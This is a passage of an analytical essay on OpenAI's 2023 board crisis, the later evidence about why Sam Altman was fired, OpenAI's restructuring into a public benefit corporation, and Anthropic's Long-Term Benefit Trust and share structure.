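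Taken literally, the remark is too strong. Microsoft had helped make one decision so hard to sustain that the directors reversed it, but it gained only a non-voting board observer from the talks. If it could simply have given the board orders, it would hardly have needed five days or accepted D'Angelo as a director. Weissman more convincingly pointed out that the directors lost their seats after doing what they understood to be their duty, which was bound to affect how their successors thought about doing the same.

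### Newton's reply and the case for bad execution

Newton published his article on the same Monday. He agreed with the conventional view that the old board had overplayed its hand. But he thought it was too early to call the story over and "wouldn't be surprised" by another twist or two, because Altman had not created the new board, the inquiry had not started, and the departing directors would eventually speak.

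Newton also explained the board's defeat differently. Once the directors had a majority for firing Altman, they hurried, because they expected him to muster enormous resources against them if he found out. In their haste they made no plan for the employees' disbelief. They then declined to give specific reasons, and "in the end their silence doomed them". Levine's column explains why the staff of a lab like OpenAI would tend to resist its board, but Newton's account suggests that this revolt might have been avoidable.

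Two commentators whom Mowshowitz quotes argued over the same question. The philosopher Toby Ord turned Altman's June remark against him by saying that the world now knew the board could not fire Altman, and "I think that's important". Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, replied that the world had learned only that the staff would not accept the decision without good supporting arguments. Nobody knew whether they would have accepted it if the board had given such arguments.

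The employees' letter gives Bensinger some support, since they complained in it at length about the missing evidence. But people who stand to lose a lot of money may demand strong evidence, and a well-explained dismissal would still have put the share sale at risk. Mowshowitz expected that if Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo ever decided to fire Altman again, they would handle it very differently and get a different result. Newton was less sure that an inquiry could change the employees' minds. Because nearly all of them supported Altman, he wrote, it was unclear what the investigators would have to find to justify removing him.

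## How the argument held up, 2024 to 2026

### Why the board fired Altman

Levine was guessing when he wrote that the directors "apparently" objected to fast commercialisation. The first official answer came in March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale inquiry, which Mowshowitz reprints. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews, the lawyers concluded that a loss of trust between the directors and Altman had prompted his firing, and that worries about safety, security, the speed of development or OpenAI's finances had not.

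The lawyers also found that the board's announcement had given its reasons accurately and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman, although his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board endorsed his return, gave him back his board seat and added three new directors.

Several facts weaken this summary as evidence of what Altman did or did not do. OpenAI wrote it, and The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the company had never released a written report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the inquiry, owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. One person interviewed for the inquiry told The Washington Post that the lawyers had offered no way to share information confidentially. The summary is more credible on why the directors fired Altman, because those directors say much the same.

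Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, in an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said Altman had for years kept information from the directors and misrepresented events at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic, and she said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened anyone.

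Sutskever described the same complaint in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. His 52-page memo, written at the outside directors' request, had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of his evidence had come from Murati. The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages alleging that Altman had misled executives and directors, particularly about safety.

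The board's concerns about trust and safety are hard to separate. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes from a May 2025 article by the journalist Karen Hao, which drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Hao reported that the board already knew of a breach in the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. She also reported that Sutskever told three directors he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The directors seem to have fired Altman because they did not believe him, and his honesty seems to have mattered so much to them partly because of what he was building. So Levine's guess was wrong about the immediate cause, but not wildly wrong about what worried them.

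Levine's argument about control still holds after this correction, because it never depended on the directors' motive. So does his general case for a board that can shut a laboratory down, because it is about the purpose of such a board. But that case fits this firing less well than it seemed to at the time. Any company's board might fire a chief executive it could not believe, and enthusiasm for building AGI explains less of the employees' revolt if it was over a popular boss and a share sale.

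In his deposition, Sutskever also attributed to Toner the remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. He said she was disagreeing with executives who had told the board that the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would be inconsistent with the mission. Levine had defended the remark by imagining a board that deletes unsafe code, but the actual conversation was about whether to give in to a threat of resignations.

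### Could the board have won?

Later evidence gives considerable support to the view that the directors lost because of their own mistakes. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and "did not anticipate" that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

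The directors misjudged Murati as well. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had been a major source of the complaints about Altman, a claim she strongly denied. The directors made her interim chief executive, apparently without being sure of her support, and she soon joined the calls for Altman's return.

Mowshowitz conceded that the directors had some excuse, because chief executives rarely fight a dismissal as Altman did. He contrasted the firing with the removals at Uber and WeWork. But he thought the directors had made a "massive error". Altman was known to relish such fights and had no equity in OpenAI to lose if it collapsed. The directors also lacked the employees' trust, had no secure choice of permanent successor, and were unwilling to justify themselves.

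A better explanation might not have saved the directors. Toner said that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, which is why the directors took years to act. Employees who saw the same list of incidents in November 2023 might have found each one as minor as Altman said it was, especially with a share sale two weeks away. In Hao's account, the board was unclear about its reasons, some employees feared losing millions of dollars, and Sutskever began to waver once OpenAI looked likely to fall apart.

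When the directors' reasons came out in 2024, no second revolt followed. By then the sale had gone through and Altman was secure, so the lack of a revolt may not show that the staff would never have accepted those reasons. People who left OpenAI also had a reason to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that they could lose their vested equity if they broke a promise not to disparage the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents.

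The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter blame the structure more than the execution. Their paper, which Gioino (2026) describes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000 and let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors likewise "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", since Altman stayed while they and several leading safety researchers left.

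Fried is right about the result, but the comparison does not show that OpenAI's board was bound to lose. Unilever could overrule its directors itself, whereas nobody at OpenAI could overrule the board without the directors' signatures. Toner and McCauley went further than Fried in an article for The Economist, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They were generalising from a single case, their own defeat. Money and staff made the board's defeat likely, and the board's silence and haste probably explain why it lost so quickly. If the board had had Murati's firm support and its evidence ready, it might have kept enough staff to go on, though it would still have needed Microsoft.

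### Levine's later columns

In June 2024, after Sutskever had left OpenAI and announced a new laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, Levine wrote that OpenAI's founders had wanted to build AGI safely and without outside commercial pressure. In the same passage, which Willison quotes, he adds that every so often OpenAI "shoots out a new AI firm" that hopes to do the same, "free of the commercial pressures at OpenAI".

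The joke extends Levine's argument about staff who can leave. In November 2023, the employees threatening to leave wanted Altman back. When people leave because they think OpenAI is too commercial, the board loses the employees most likely to support it against Altman. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 over the resources the team received and joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team. But a new laboratory also needs computing power and investors. Fried and Reiter note that neither Sutskever nor Murati, who later founded her own company, gave anyone the power to override investors for the sake of a mission.

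By October 2024 OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a more conventional company. In *Who Owns OpenAI?*, Levine (2024) discussed a question from The Wall Street Journal about how much of the new company Microsoft should get for the nearly $14 billion it had put into the old one. He titled the passage "Waterfall", the financial term for the order in which claimants collect money. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $157 billion, but Microsoft's claim on profits was capped, while the charity's was not. To convert both claims into ordinary shares, someone had to estimate how likely OpenAI was to earn enough to reach that cap.

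The original plan would also have ended the charity's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part on 5 May 2025, though the charity's claim on the profits would still change. Levine published "OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal" the next day.

Levine's estimate that the old caps totalled about $272 billion gives a rough idea of what that change was worth, assuming that investors would have collected first. If OpenAI eventually produced $852 billion for its owners, which was its valuation in June 2026, the charity would have received the last $580 billion, or 68%, under the caps. The 26% stake it accepted in October 2025 would bring it about $222 billion. If OpenAI produced only $200 billion, the charity would have got nothing under the caps but would get $52 billion from its stake. The charity would get the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI produced about $368 billion.

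This comparison makes the old terms look somewhat better than they were, because it leaves out the growth in Microsoft's cap from 2025 and assumes that OpenAI could have become so valuable without offering new investors an unlimited return. Still, the charity gave up much of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely successful, which was the case OpenAI had designed the cap for, and gained a share of the value if OpenAI's success is more modest.

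### OpenAI after the restructuring

The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake, while Microsoft got 27%. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still gave the Foundation's stake as 26% in November 2026, though issuing new shares would normally reduce it.

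The Foundation's control comes from a single special share, called Class N, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the company's board. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the articles of incorporation leave undefined. Catherine Bracy and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, are campaigners whose coalition wants the US securities regulator to pause OpenAI's planned flotation or set conditions on it, so they have reason to stress the risks to investors. But Stokel-Walker, citing OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, also reports that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director.

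That agreement lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In 2023 the board's most obvious option was to fire the chief executive. Delaying one product is a much smaller step, and employees are less likely to resign over it than over the loss of their boss. This seems an improvement, although the committee must be willing to use the power. Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model.

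Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly accounted for this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

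Fried thinks the new directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, and says Altman selected the current board himself. That overstates Altman's role, at least at the start, because the first three directors were chosen in a negotiation in which he did not get everything he wanted. Mowshowitz saw no strong ties between Altman and the three outsiders who joined in March 2024. He worried more that none of them seemed to understand AI well enough to check Altman's technical claims, whereas the old board had included Sutskever and Toner.

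Musk's lawsuit could have undone much of this, because he had asked the court to remove Altman and reverse the conversion to a for-profit business. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Because the verdict rested on the time limit, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The testimony from Toner, Nadella and Sutskever was more useful than the verdict for judging Levine's columns.

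### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 tried a different way of protecting a mission from investors. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the company's directors, currently four of seven. The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October 2026: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

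Anthropic's original design let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this "a kind of failsafe". Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will back off before a crisis. OpenAI's investors had no such vote in 2023 and had to rely on other kinds of pressure. The vote makes a repeat of November 2023 less likely, but partly because it makes the trustees less willing to defy investors.

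The filing that Anthropic made in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, changed who holds the power. Lichtenberg describes the new share classes:

- Class T is the trust's single share, which elects the majority of the board.
- Class F is also a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. It has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
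- Class A is the stock on sale to the public. However many of these shares exist, they carry at most 49.9% of that vote.
- Class N, unlike OpenAI's share of the same name, normally has no vote. Its holders include Amazon and Google.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, the people the trustees are supposed to oversee can remove them. Levine thought the board, not the staff, should be able to shut a laboratory down, and Anthropic's design goes against his advice on this point. The trustees also have no clear say over individual products. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

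Both companies have protected their guardians from shareholder votes much better than from financial pressure. Amazon and Google can do little with their Class N shares, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. If the trust's directors held back an important model, the revenue would stop, but Anthropic would still have to meet those commitments. OpenAI is in a similar position. An analyst told O'Brien that it had few places besides the stock market to raise the capital it needed. Fried expects that if investors dislike the Foundation's powers, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen them. The need for capital would then have weakened the board without any confrontation.

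Staff can still leave either company, though hiring them all would now cost a rival far more. In 2023, Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost $25 billion, about 29% of the company's $86 billion valuation. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, and the same proportion of that would be about $436 billion. This is a crude guide, and a rival could do serious damage by hiring a few dozen of the right people.

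Under the terms in Anthropic's filing, if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days, the Class F share disappears and the trust becomes the most powerful voter in the company. Most of the founders would then have left Anthropic, and the trustees would have more legal control over it than OpenAI's investors ever had over OpenAI.
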